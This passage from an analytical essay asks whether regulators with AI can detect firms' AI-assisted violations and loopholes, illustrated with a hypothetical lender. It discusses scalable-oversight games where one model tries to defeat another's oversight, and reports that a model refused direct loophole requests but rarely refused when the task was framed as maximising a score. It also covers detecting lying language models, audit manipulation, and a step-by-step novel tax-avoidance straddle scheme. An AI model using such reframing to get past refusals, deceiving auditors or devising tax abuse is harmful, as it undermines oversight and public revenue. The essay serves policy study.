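The other concern is that agencies will become dependent on AI systems and their suppliers. Contractors were involved in developing 72% of the deployed systems for which the inventories recorded a developer. If an agency automates its experts' work and then lets them go, it may be unable to notice faults, change suppliers or return to the old method. Vaintrob accepts much of this and adds that whoever controls a government system could use it to obtain sensitive data.

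Vaintrob's main reply is that nobody can set a single speed for the whole government, so it makes more sense to judge each measure by its effect on both speed and safety. Some measures help with both. Technical staff can choose better products and test them independently. Agencies could accept one another's security approvals, and clearer rules could separate low-risk uses from dangerous ones. To reduce errors, Vaintrob prefers a few strong safeguards, automated where possible, because agencies under pressure will drop burdensome ones. She also wants backup systems and qualified people who can take over if the AI fails. To limit suppliers' influence, she suggests separating the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate the companies that sell it. She concedes that even steady adoption could make officials complacent, and that preparation cannot remove every risk.

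Some evidence supports starting early. The World Bank staff observe that, in emerging and developing economies, the authorities with more advanced uses of generative AI had generally been experimenting with AI for six to eight years. That may be because experience helps, or because better-funded authorities both start earlier and get further. Recent evidence from the United States is less encouraging. Agencies there reported 69% more AI uses in 2025 than in 2024, while recruitment of AI specialists fell. Vaintrob's argument depends on adoption building expertise inside government, but an agency that uses AI mainly to make up for lost staff could develop the dependence that the critics fear and gain little expertise.

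In case governments remain slow, Vaintrob also proposes independent auditors whom governments could authorise to work on their behalf, and teams of outside experts ready to join agencies in an emergency. Such an auditor could check Merrow's loans with a newer model than the regulator had installed.

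## Whether finding violations is harder than committing them

The third premise of the reply is that a regulator that has and uses a current model can find violations. Equal tools do not guarantee this, because the two sides have different tasks. Merrow Credit has to disguise one kind of fee, while its regulator has to notice that fee among all the lawful ones. A search asymmetry is a difference in difficulty between committing or hiding a violation and finding it, when both sides have equal tools. It can favour either side.

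### Advantages on each side

Merrow can put a false entry in any product or month, so the regulator has to consider all of them. Merrow also knows where the evidence is. One loan file and the borrower's statement that she never wanted the budgeting service would prove the violation in minutes, but Merrow has no reason to show them to anyone. There is no short proof that Merrow's books are free of violations, because any file the regulator hasn't read could contain a false entry.

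A firm with one large thing to hide, such as a single bribe, needs to succeed only once, but Merrow earns £90 per loan and has to repeat the violation many times to make much money. If each false entry had an independent 1% chance of discovery, the chance that 500 of them all stayed hidden would be about 0.7%, and one discovery might justify a demand for the remaining files. Assuming independence is generous to the regulator, though, because a disguise that gets past its model once will probably get past it every time.

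The regulator also has advantages. Judging whether a suspicious fee is legitimate is often easier than inventing one that makes money, satisfies the accountants and leaves plausible records. The regulator can also design its search after seeing what firms have done. And because records persist, it can reread old files with each new model it gets, for as long as the law lets it reopen old cases.

Schemes also tend to need accomplices, any of whom may talk. AI weakens this advantage for regulators, because an obedient system can do the bookkeeping in place of a clerk who might report it. Some harmful conduct may not even need an agreement. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and points to real-world evidence from German petrol stations. In such cases, a competition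 authority would find no emails between rivals agreeing on a price.

### Inspection games

Mathematicians have studied contests like this, called inspection games, since the early 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned work on verifying treaties. In these games, an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party obeys the rules, and that party anticipates the checks.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. Suppose a ticket costs £3, the fine for travelling without one is £60, and checking a passenger costs £1.50. Nobody would pay if inspectors never checked, but checking everyone would bring in no fines because all passengers would have tickets. The equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, lies in between. Inspectors check 5% of passengers (the fare divided by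 the fine), so that dodging costs £3 on average, the same as a ticket. The share of passengers who dodge is 2.5% (the cost of a check divided by the fine), so that fines just cover the cost of checking.

In this model, cheaper inspection means fewer violations. If AI cut the cost of a check to 15p, dodging would fall to 0.25%, because any higher rate would make extra checks profitable. That supports the reply, but the model assumes that checks are always correct and that nobody sees them coming. In 1997 Munich's inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus explains this partly by habitual dodgers who recognised the inspectors in time to avoid being checked.

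A firm can also count a regulator's visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who must spread a few visits over a longer period. In a simple case, a regulator has one visit to use in two months, and a firm that can break the rule once gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if the regulator catches it. If the regulator always visited in the same month, the firm could safely break the rule in the other, so both sides randomise. In the first month, the regulator visits with probability 1/3 and the firm breaks the rule with probability 1/3. If the firm obeys in the first month and sees the regulator use its visit, it breaks the rule in the second without risk. The firm gets away with a violation 4/9 of the time, the regulator catches it 1/9 of the time, and the firm obeys throughout in the remaining 4/9.

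The regulator does better if it can publicly commit to its random schedule. Von Stengel shows that the firm then obeys as long as any visits remain. In this example, that cuts the chance of a successful violation from 4/9 to 1/3. If the regulator can inspect every month, the firm has no gap to wait for and obeys throughout. AI that reads every month's records comes close to inspecting every month, if it recognises the violations they contain.

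Imperfect detection can still deter violations. In a second model, on arms control, Avenhaus finds that the inspected party complies if the chance of detection exceeds the gain from a violation divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. If Merrow gained £90 from a false fee and lost £270 when caught, a detection rate above 25% would deter it. If it lost £810, the rate would only have to exceed 10%, though whether a regulator can impose such a penalty depends on the courts.

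False alarms make deterrence harder. An inspector facing an obedient firm can find only false alarms, which it wants to avoid, so it has a reason to stop looking, and once it stops, the firm has a reason to cheat. Avenhaus shows that steady obedience is possible again if the inspector credibly announces its method in advance, including the rate of false alarms it will accept. Firms can also falsify the data, which *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats as a separate strategic problem, and reading falsified data faster does not solve that problem.

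### Ten violations in a million records

Suppose the lenders that Merrow's regulator oversees hold 1,000,000 loan records, and 10 of them contain a disguised fee. Officials read a random sample of 10,000, or 1%. Each violation has a 99% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. To raise that to 95%, officials would need to read about 259,000 records.

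An AI system that reads every record, catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of lawful loans would find nine of the ten violations, but it would also flag about 1,000 lawful loans. Fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct because violations are so rare. If violations were more common, a larger share of the same system's flags would be correct.

| Violations in 1,000,000 records | Chance that a 1% sample contains any | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
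|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 9,000 | 990 | 90% |

AI removes the sampling problem, but officials still have to verify what it flags, and that workload depends on how long each check takes. At ten minutes per file, one official could check all 1,009 flags in a little over four weeks, whereas reading the million files by hand would take roughly a century of working time. But if each flag required an interview with the borrower and a reply from the lender, taking two working days in all, the checks would occupy nine officials for a year and confirm nine fees worth £810 in total. That effort is hard to justify for nine isolated fees, but it makes sense for serious violations or for small ones that lead to something larger.

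A second test could remove most of the false flags. If it kept 90% of the true flags and only 5% of the false ones, about 8 true flags and 50 false ones would remain. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first, so asking the same model twice may achieve little. A different model, or different evidence such as the borrower's bank statements, would be more useful. Merrow can also raise the error rate by describing genuine and fake budgeting services in the same words, which makes its lawful loans look more like its unlawful ones.

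### Checking what AI finds

Cybersecurity had a similar verification problem in 2026. Merrow's false entries were deliberate and software flaws rarely are, but in both cases AI searches a huge body of material for rare defects and someone has to confirm each one. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic used Claude Mythos to search open-source software. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), the model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by May. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8%, but that sample was probably not random, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

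The model was worse at judging how serious the flaws were. Of its ratings for 27 findings with official identifiers, independent scorers and the software's maintainers disagreed with 14, 13 of which were too high. Severity often depended on how people install and protect the software, which is hard to tell from the code. A loan file may likewise leave out the crucial fact, such as what a salesperson told the borrower.

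Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported that the total had grown to 37,966 findings by early November, of which public records showed 217, or about 0.6%, had been fixed. Anthropic had said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". It also released a tool that lets maintainers do more of the checking themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

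The security vendor VulnCheck found in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but recorded only 15 more fixes. The true number of fixes may be higher, because Anthropic had published details of only about a fifth of its findings. Even so, findings were clearly accumulating much faster than they were being checked and fixed.

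AI may also make verification cheap. Bloomberg Opinion's editorial *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites a tool that took about 22 minutes and $3.60 to verify each suspected flaw when Microsoft tested it on the Linux operating system. At that price, checking all 1,009 flagged loans would cost about $3,600. A regulator's costs would probably fall by less, however, because a computer can often confirm a software flaw by making the program fail, while no comparable test shows whether a borrower freely chose a budgeting service.

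### When more effort favours the defender

Better AI lets both sides search harder, and it is not obvious which side gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that in some conflicts growing investment favours attackers at first and defenders later. In their cybersecurity example, a system contains N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The expected number that only the attacker knows about is A × (N − D)/N.

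If an attacker and a defender search for the same 10 flaws with equal effort and each finds one, the attacker has an average of 0.9 flaws that the defender missed. That average peaks at 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. Early on, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so extra effort gives the attacker more to use. Later, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, so few are left for the attacker to use.

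Garfinkel and Dafoe set out four conditions that together produce this pattern. Fully covering a weak point must stop attacks there, the defender must eventually be able to cover every point, there must be gaps before then, and the attack as a whole must depend on success at individual points. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors sometimes miss and would get in one another's way if a ship fired enough of them. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting and the two sides fire equal numbers, an average of two missiles get through when each side fires 10, and 20 get through when each side fires 100.

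Oversight of firms resembles both the software case and the missile case. If there are a limited number of ways to disguise a fee, a regulator could learn to recognise nearly all of them. But the software calculation assumes that no new flaws appear, whereas Merrow keeps designing products and issuing loans. And if the regulator's AI always misses a tenth of violations, the number it misses will grow with the number committed, as with missiles.

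Garfinkel and Dafoe add that automated tools may find the same flaws as one another, which would help defenders by leaving attackers fewer flaws that only they know about. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of such overlap in May 2026, saying that different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. For Merrow's regulator, though, overlap can be a weakness, because it lets Merrow test its disguises in advance.

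The 2026 evidence on whether attackers or defenders are gaining is mixed. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, note that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities passed 100,000 in November, more than double the total for 2025. But Bloomberg Opinion cites a Google report that hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of those found in the first half of the year, though some attacks may come later or go unnoticed.

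Repair has been much slower than discovery. Kumari (2026), in *AI makes finding open source flaws easier*, cites research in which serious flaws in applications took an average of about 55 days to fix. In a separate study of flaws in third-party components, about half were still open after 358 days. Attackers, meanwhile, may be getting faster. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack before defenders finish the repair. Rushing repairs can also cause problems. Hendrix and Faler point to a week of outages at large organisations that may have resulted from rushed repairs.

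Slow repair changes the results of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it. If both sides find nine of the ten flaws and the defender fixes its nine at once, the attacker has an average of 0.9 flaws left to exploit. If the defender has fixed only three, the attacker has 6.3. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that defenders gain an advantage only if they invest in defence. For a regulator, repair means stopping the fee and getting borrowers their money back. If AI multiplied the regulator's findings but its enforcement team stayed the same size, Merrow could keep charging a fee the regulator already knew about.

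There may also be no single balance to measure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that "offense-defense balance" can refer to how often attacks happen, how much damage they do or how difficult they are, and expresses doubt that one overall measure is feasible. A regulator could likewise catch a larger share of violations and still miss the most harmful ones.

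### Equal models and unequal tasks

Two equally capable models can still differ in how well they do their particular jobs. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied games in which one AI model oversees another that tries to defeat the oversight. They gave each model a score for each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the overseer's score is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of success is

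1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning when its score equals its opponent's. That chance falls to 36% if the opponent is 100 points ahead, 24% at 200 points and about 9% at 400.

These scores measure skill at a role in one game, not general capability. Engels and colleagues found that the relation between skill and general capability varies considerably by task. In debates, greater general capability raised the overseer's score but barely changed the debaters'. In code inspection, it raised the opponent's score much more steeply than the overseer's.

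The difference matters when both sides upgrade together. Suppose Merrow and its regulator start evenly matched, then both move to a model with 400 more points of general capability. If each of those points adds one point to Merrow's skill at hiding fees but only half a point to the regulator's skill at finding them, the regulator's chance of success drops from 50% to 24%. If the rates are reversed, it rises to 76%. Engels and colleagues tested simple games, not loan books, so their results don't establish which case applies to financial regulation, but they do show that either is possible when both sides have equal tools.

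Regulators have some control over how hard violations are to find, because the rules determine what they have to look for. A rule could require Merrow to keep a separate signed request for every optional service, with a missing request counting as a violation. The regulator's AI would then check whether each request exists, which is easier than working out what the borrower wanted, although Merrow might forge requests.

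*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) examines when a regulator can shift the burden of proof to firms in this way. In the proposed scheme, an AI provider pays to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on evidence of how its system performs. The terms should make entry profitable for providers that comply with the rule and unprofitable for those that break it. Singh and colleagues prove that such terms exist only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant and a technical condition on borderline cases holds.

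Some sensible rules fail that test. Suppose a credit-scoring model must be more than 80% accurate for both men and women. One model is 95% accurate for men and 70% for women, and another has the reverse results. Both break the rule, but a lender that chose between them at random for each applicant would be 82.5% accurate for both groups and pass. A regulator that set its terms to exclude such mixtures would also exclude some lenders whose models comply.

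Regulators can also give themselves more time to detect violations. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a study of computer security, finds that the chance of at least one breach depends heavily on the relative speed of attack and detection, and notes that defenders can slow events down by requiring human approval for risky actions. A financial regulator could require lenders to submit each new fee 30 days before charging it. Its AI could then examine the fee before any borrower had paid it, but the rule would also delay every honest lender's new product by a month.

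## Using AI to search the law for loopholes

Merrow Credit's membership scheme complies with the text of the cap on loan charges, so even a perfect search of its loan files would find no violation. The regulator has to find the gap in the rule itself. In one respect this is easier than an audit, because the law is public and the search doesn't depend on records hidden by Merrow. A regulator with the same AI could look for loopholes in the cap before Merrow does, and ask the government to close them in advance. But someone still has to check what the AI finds, and changing a rule can take years.

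### Finding loopholes by trial and error

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would discover loopholes that nobody had asked it to look for. Its benchmark, SocioHack, contains 72 simulated rule systems. For 32 of them, the researchers took real rules that people had exploited, such as those on insider trading, drug patents and airline tickets, and removed the amendments that later closed the loopholes. These amendments served as an answer key. Another 20 systems contain planted loopholes, and the last 20 move the planted loopholes into fictional worlds.

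The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better results, to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. Each round of training had four steps.

1. The model read the rules and a scoring scheme, and wrote several plans. For air travel, a plan earned one point per dollar saved and 50 points for arriving.
2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, converted each plan into actions, simulated their consequences and calculated a score.
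3. Training made the model more likely to write plans like the high-scoring ones. Plans that broke an earlier patch earned nothing.
4. The system turned each successful exploit into a patch, a new rule against it, and added the patch to the rules for the next round.

In one airline plan, travellers would buy a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and leave at the stopover, their real destination. They would carry only hand luggage, since checked bags would continue without them. With added tricks involving fuel surcharges and frequent-flyer accounts, this single plan matched nine of the ten real amendments.

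| Method | Historical patches recovered | Share of strategies matching a historical patch | Patches recovered in fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% | 52.10% |
| Repeated sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 60.60% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 59.49% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 50.92% |

Repeated sampling draws the same number of plans from the untrained model without showing it any patches. It recovered more than half of the historical patches and did better than the trained model in the fictional worlds, so the model already had much of the ability before training. The historical loopholes were also public, and descriptions of many of them were probably in the model's pretraining data. The performance of repeated sampling is fairly good news for regulators, because it is the cheaper method and a small office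 could run it on an open-weight model.

The regulator might have to phrase its request carefully, though. The model often refused when the researchers asked directly for weaknesses in the realistic rule systems, but almost never when the task was to get the highest score.

### Why patching did not end the search

In five of the historical systems, Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 rounds to 100, and the model kept finding loopholes throughout. In the drug patent system, it found 64 distinct loopholes, and the system accumulated 58 patches. Many patches banned the wording of a plan but left its underlying mechanism intact, so the model could reword the plan and continue.

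Merrow could do the same. If a new rule banned lenders from requiring membership of a sister company's club, Merrow could instead require a subscription from an unrelated company that pays it a commission. A rule that counted every payment a borrower must make to obtain the loan, whoever receives it, would close both loopholes.

Patching still had some effect. Scores in most of the five systems peaked early, and in four of them no plan in the final round passed the checks. The remaining loopholes were therefore harder to use or less profitable. However, a credit law with 58 amendments would also be hard for honest lenders to follow, and the experiment did not measure that burden. Raising the penalties in the scoring scheme to 20 times their original level delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed how many historical loopholes the model eventually recovered.

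These results come from a simulation in which one language model both calculated the scores and judged whether a strategy matched a real amendment. Human reviewers agreed with 93 of the 100 matching decisions they checked, although the two initial reviewers agreed with each other on only 83. No court considered whether the plans were lawful. Liu and colleagues treat the results as evidence that the mechanism exists, not as a measure of economic damage.

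### Generating and checking tax strategies

Tax law provides a harder test, because experts can judge whether a proposed scheme would work under actual statutes. *Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) proposed using AI to find tax-minimisation strategies so that Congress or the Treasury could shut them down proactively. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested several models on 36 known American strategies, most from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions.

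In one experiment, researchers gave AI models the relevant legal texts, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked them to invent the steps to reach it. A tax expert graded the results. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, produced 11 workable strategies in 36 attempts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced seven. The researchers had already selected the laws that made each known scheme possible, so the models did not have to search the whole tax code.

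One of the 11 appears to be new. It uses a straddle, a pair of financial contracts in which one side gains whatever the other loses, held in a fund that passes its gains and losses on to its participants. Suppose a taxpayer owns 90% of the fund when it sells the losing side for a $100 loss, so $90 of the loss goes to the taxpayer. Other participants then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%, and the fund sells the winning side for a $100 gain, of which the taxpayer receives $10. The fund has broken even, but the taxpayer can claim a net loss of $80. Because both sales fall in the same tax year, the scheme avoids Congress's restrictions on straddles.

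The models were worse at recognising schemes that fail. The researchers changed one step in each known strategy so that it could no longer work, then asked the models whether the altered strategy was "viable". Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly approved 20 of the 36, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro approved 14 and OpenAI's o3 approved 12. When asked instead whether the broken strategies were "correct", all three models rejected every one, but this is not evidence of skill, because the researchers had rewritten the broken steps until the models rejected them.

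A taxpayer can profit from a scheme that is viable but not correct. "Viable" corresponds to the American standard of a "reasonable basis", which can protect a taxpayer who discloses the scheme from penalties even if it later fails in court. If a scheme saves a company $1 million in tax and costs $50,000 in fees, the company can expect to gain $450,000 before interest, even with a 50% chance that the tax authority challenges the scheme and wins.

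The tax authority needs to know whether the scheme would survive in court. If not, the authority can challenge it under existing law; otherwise, it has to seek a new rule. Mistakes in checking waste scarce expertise. Suppose a model generates 100 strategies, of which 31 work, roughly o1-preview's rate. A checker with Claude Sonnet 4's error rates would approve about 30 of the working strategies and 38 of the broken ones, so most of its approvals would be wrong. With o3's error rates, it would approve about 30 working strategies and 23 broken ones. These error rates come from a test in which the broken strategies closely resembled real ones, and cruder mistakes may be easier to catch. But when the models graded newly generated strategies, their grades agreed poorly with the expert's.

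### Simulating companies and searching statutes

Translating the law into computer code can make checking more reliable, because the computer applies every rule exactly. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, did this for a selection of corporate and tax laws. Their program simulated a multinational company that could create subsidiaries and move or license its intellectual property between them. It generated many corporate structures with the same sales in the same countries and ranked them by profit after tax. The profits fell in sharp steps, which pointed to loopholes, because they would have been nearly equal if the law treated equivalent businesses alike.

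The plans in the most profitable group relied on two Dutch tax provisions about three times each, compared with less than once in the other groups. A second program looked for structures that the profitable plans had in common. It found one in which an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, licensed its property to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the rest of the corporate group. This is the core of the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme that companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

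The researchers already knew about that scheme and chose laws that made it possible, so the result does not show that the method can find unknown schemes. The method is also limited by the difficulty of translating legal rules into computer code, which Fratrič and colleagues found that even larger language models did not do well enough. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that, without such code, OpenAI's GPT-4o identified an inconsistency in the American tax code with only one of three prompting strategies.

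Some legal flaws do damage even if nobody plans to exploit them. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) studies undiscovered flaws that cause serious disruption as soon as someone notices them, before any court has ruled, and that take weeks or months to fix. Its main example is the Australian constitution, which has barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 it emerged that several politicians held a second citizenship under foreign law, and the deputy prime minister lost his post. The crisis took about 18 months to resolve.

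To test whether AI could find such flaws, lawyers made small changes that broke real statutes in ways a reader could easily miss. One change narrowed a few technical definitions so that conduct most people would expect to be illegal was no longer prohibited. Six models then reviewed the altered statutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding 10% of the flaws, with a margin of error of 13.5 percentage points. The other five scored between about 2% and 7%.

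This is far below the recovery rates in SocioHack, partly because a SocioHack model could succeed with any plan that raised its score, whereas Sadler and Sherburn accepted only the one flaw that the lawyers had planted. As in the search for false fees, Merrow needs only one loophole, while its regulator has to look for all of them.

### Evidence from newer models

The tax and statute tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with the best models of 2026. The closest new evidence comes from researchers in Germany who used language models to find "a substantial number of vulnerabilities" in German law. They believe nobody had recorded any of these before. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes them in *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026) and presents their work as a demonstration of a risk he had written about since 2021. The researchers published only examples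 they thought would not cause serious harm, and it is uncertain whether German courts would accept the exploits.

Newer models still make many mistakes in ordinary legal research. In Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, an answer counts as correct only if it meets every requirement on a checklist. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, at 55.77%, and several other 2026 models were within a percentage point of it. The benchmark does not test whether models can find loopholes, but a tax authority that used such a model to check schemes would need experts to review its conclusions.

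### How long repairs take

SocioHack patched its rules after every round of training. Real legislatures are much slower, as the American law on generic drugs shows. Under the Hatch–Waxman Act, a drug company that sued a generic competitor over a patent could delay the competitor's approval by 30 months, and some companies obtained several delays in a row. Congress limited these delays to one per application in 2003. Companies also paid competitors to postpone generic versions, and in 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that such deals could violate competition law. Bills to stop "product hopping", in which a company moves patients to a slightly altered drug before a generic version arrives, were still not law in 2026.

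In SocioHack, the trained model proposed patches for all three practices in a single run, in roughly the order the real reforms appeared. It may have memorized some of those reforms. Better discovery would not have solved the remaining problem, product hopping, because legislators already know about it and have drafted a bill against it but have not passed the bill.

The benefit of faster discovery therefore depends on how much of the total delay comes from discovery. Suppose Merrow makes 10,000 loans a month and collects £90 on each through the membership scheme, or £900,000 a month. If the regulator takes a year to notice and the government takes 18 months to change the rule, borrowers pay £27 million. If AI lets the regulator notice within a month, they still pay £17.1 million. If Merrow's AI has another scheme ready when the new rule takes effect, borrowers may keep paying.

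Governments are also trying to use AI to make rules faster. McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, reports that the US Department of Education is experimenting with AI to draft regulations, and that the Trump administration reportedly plans to use Google's Gemini for transport rules. AI can also shorten consultations. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a British government tool that sorted more than 50,000 responses about water regulation into themes in around two hours, after which experts spent 22 hours checking the results. But firms can use AI to flood the same consultations, and a bill that a powerful industry opposes still needs a majority, however quickly it is drafted.

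### Testing laws before they take effect

Regulators are better placed to deal with loopholes before a rule takes effect, when a drafter can change the bill in an afternoon and no firm has yet built a business on its mistakes. In Estonia, a drafting error let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. Stokel-Walker reports that a member of the public found the error with a home-made AI checker, and that Prime Minister Kristen Michal has since encouraged parliament to consider using such tools. A check before the vote could have prevented the loss.

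Liu and colleagues likewise suggest that regulators use reinforcement learning to attack proposed rules. Their model, trained on historical loopholes, also did well on unseen planted ones, so training on loopholes in old rules may help a model find them in new rules. They insist that experts verify the model's suggestions. Testing a bill would not catch every problem, however, because a law can develop a flaw when other laws change. Australia's rule on dual citizenship, for example, depended on other countries' citizenship laws, which its parliament does not control. Regulators would have to repeat the search as related laws changed.

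### Rules that cover unknown loopholes

Governments can also write rules that apply to schemes nobody has thought of yet. Many tax systems have anti-avoidance rules, which let authorities disregard an arrangement that exists mainly to exploit a loophole. Courts can do something similar by interpreting a statute according to its purpose. If the credit law had such a rule, Merrow's regulator could treat the membership as a charge on the loan without waiting for an amendment. The German researchers whom Schneier quotes think that courts already defeat most exploits through interpretation.

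The new tax strategy from o1-preview illustrates this protection. Its steps worked under the legal texts the model received. But in a follow-up article, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026), the researchers judged it "probably a loser in court and likely a reportable transaction". A model that searches only the text of the law can therefore overestimate the number of usable loopholes.

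Broad rules can leave honest businesses unsure what is allowed. A shopping club that offers its members cheap loans, for example, might not know whether its membership fee counts towards the cap. Fratrič and colleagues warn of the same problem with restrictions that a computer derives from simulated tax schemes, and recommend targeting only the most serious cases. AI may not be much help in telling exploitative schemes from legitimate ones. When Liu and colleagues asked their trained model to review the loopholes it had found, it recognised only 37% of them as exploitative. Anti-avoidance rules also shift work from legislators to courts, where Merrow can contest each decision.

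Disclosure duties reduce the need to search. American taxpayers must report certain kinds of transaction to the tax authority, which can examine a scheme while few people are using it. Van Durme and colleagues raised the possibility of making AI-found strategies reportable as well. Such a duty would be difficult to enforce, because the finished contracts look the same whoever designed them. A duty defined by a scheme's features would be easier to enforce. It could require Merrow to report any payment to another company that a borrower must make to get a loan, and the regulator could compare Merrow's reports with borrowers' bank statements. Those statements would show the £90 membership fee, but not the other schemes that Merrow's AI had designed and that were not yet in use.

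## What regulators cannot see without access

A borrower's bank statement is valuable to the regulator because Merrow did not write it, but most of what a regulator reads comes from the firm it oversees. Suppose Merrow returns to making false entries, and its AI now adds to every loan file a false record of the borrower clicking to request the budgeting service. An honest lender whose borrowers really clicked would hold identical files. If a tenth of all such files are forgeries, the chance that a given file is forged is still 10% after the regulator's AI reads it, however capable that AI is. A rule that flags 30% of the forgeries will also flag 30% of the honest files, because it has no difference to detect.

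Real forgeries are rarely perfect. For example, Merrow's forged clicks might all come exactly two seconds after the page loads, and a capable model would detect the pattern. But Merrow can first use the same model to find and remove such traces. The regulator can then distinguish the two lenders only with evidence from elsewhere, such as a borrower's memory, Merrow's server logs or the owner's instruction to the AI. The reply's fourth premise is that this evidence reaches the regulator.

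The same problem arises when AI makes the decisions. Suppose Merrow uses a model to approve or refuse applicants, and the law says that approval rates for men and women may not differ by more than five percentage points. The regulator can send test applications and count the approvals. What it learns depends on its model access, which is how much of an AI system an auditor may see, from outputs alone to internal computations. It also depends on whether Merrow engages in audit manipulation, which is giving the auditor answers or records that differ from the system's ordinary behavior.

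### What access adds to an audit

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, compared the value of model access with the value of more data and computing power. A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, then turns the result into a score and the score into an answer. The researchers first gave auditors only the answer, then added the score and the hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the answer. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the auditor's detector, a small neural network that they trained for each audit.

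Access made little difference to measuring unfairness. The researchers trained 1,650 simple classifiers, and the detector had to estimate the gap between each one's average predictions for two groups. A larger detector reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and, for all but the smallest detectors, more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, Merrow's regulator can measure it without looking inside the model, provided Merrow answers honestly.

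In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input, and the detector had to identify those answers. For example, if Merrow's model would refuse a test application, Merrow could instead return the model's decision for a similar applicant whom it would approve.

Goyal and colleagues scored detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Detectors that saw only the model's decisions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. Seeing the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06, and the first hidden layer, which is closest to the original input, another 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model improved the results little.

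The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive, and the detector judged each answer. A regulator might face a similar task if it asked Merrow's AI agent whether borrowers can refuse the budgeting service.

| What the detector could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
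|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer made 100 transcripts slightly more useful than 3,000 without it. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. More data can therefore make up for some missing access, though on average not all of it. A regulator that cannot get full access would gain most of the benefit from a single layer.

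These detectors learned to recognise one kind of lie and did much worse on others. With full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67 on new kinds. In one test, the models lied by choosing a different answer from the one they gave under neutral conditions, and the detectors did no better than chance on two of the models. More training data often made the results on new lies slightly worse. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, made a similar point about evaluations in general in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). He said it was very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the settings of the test.

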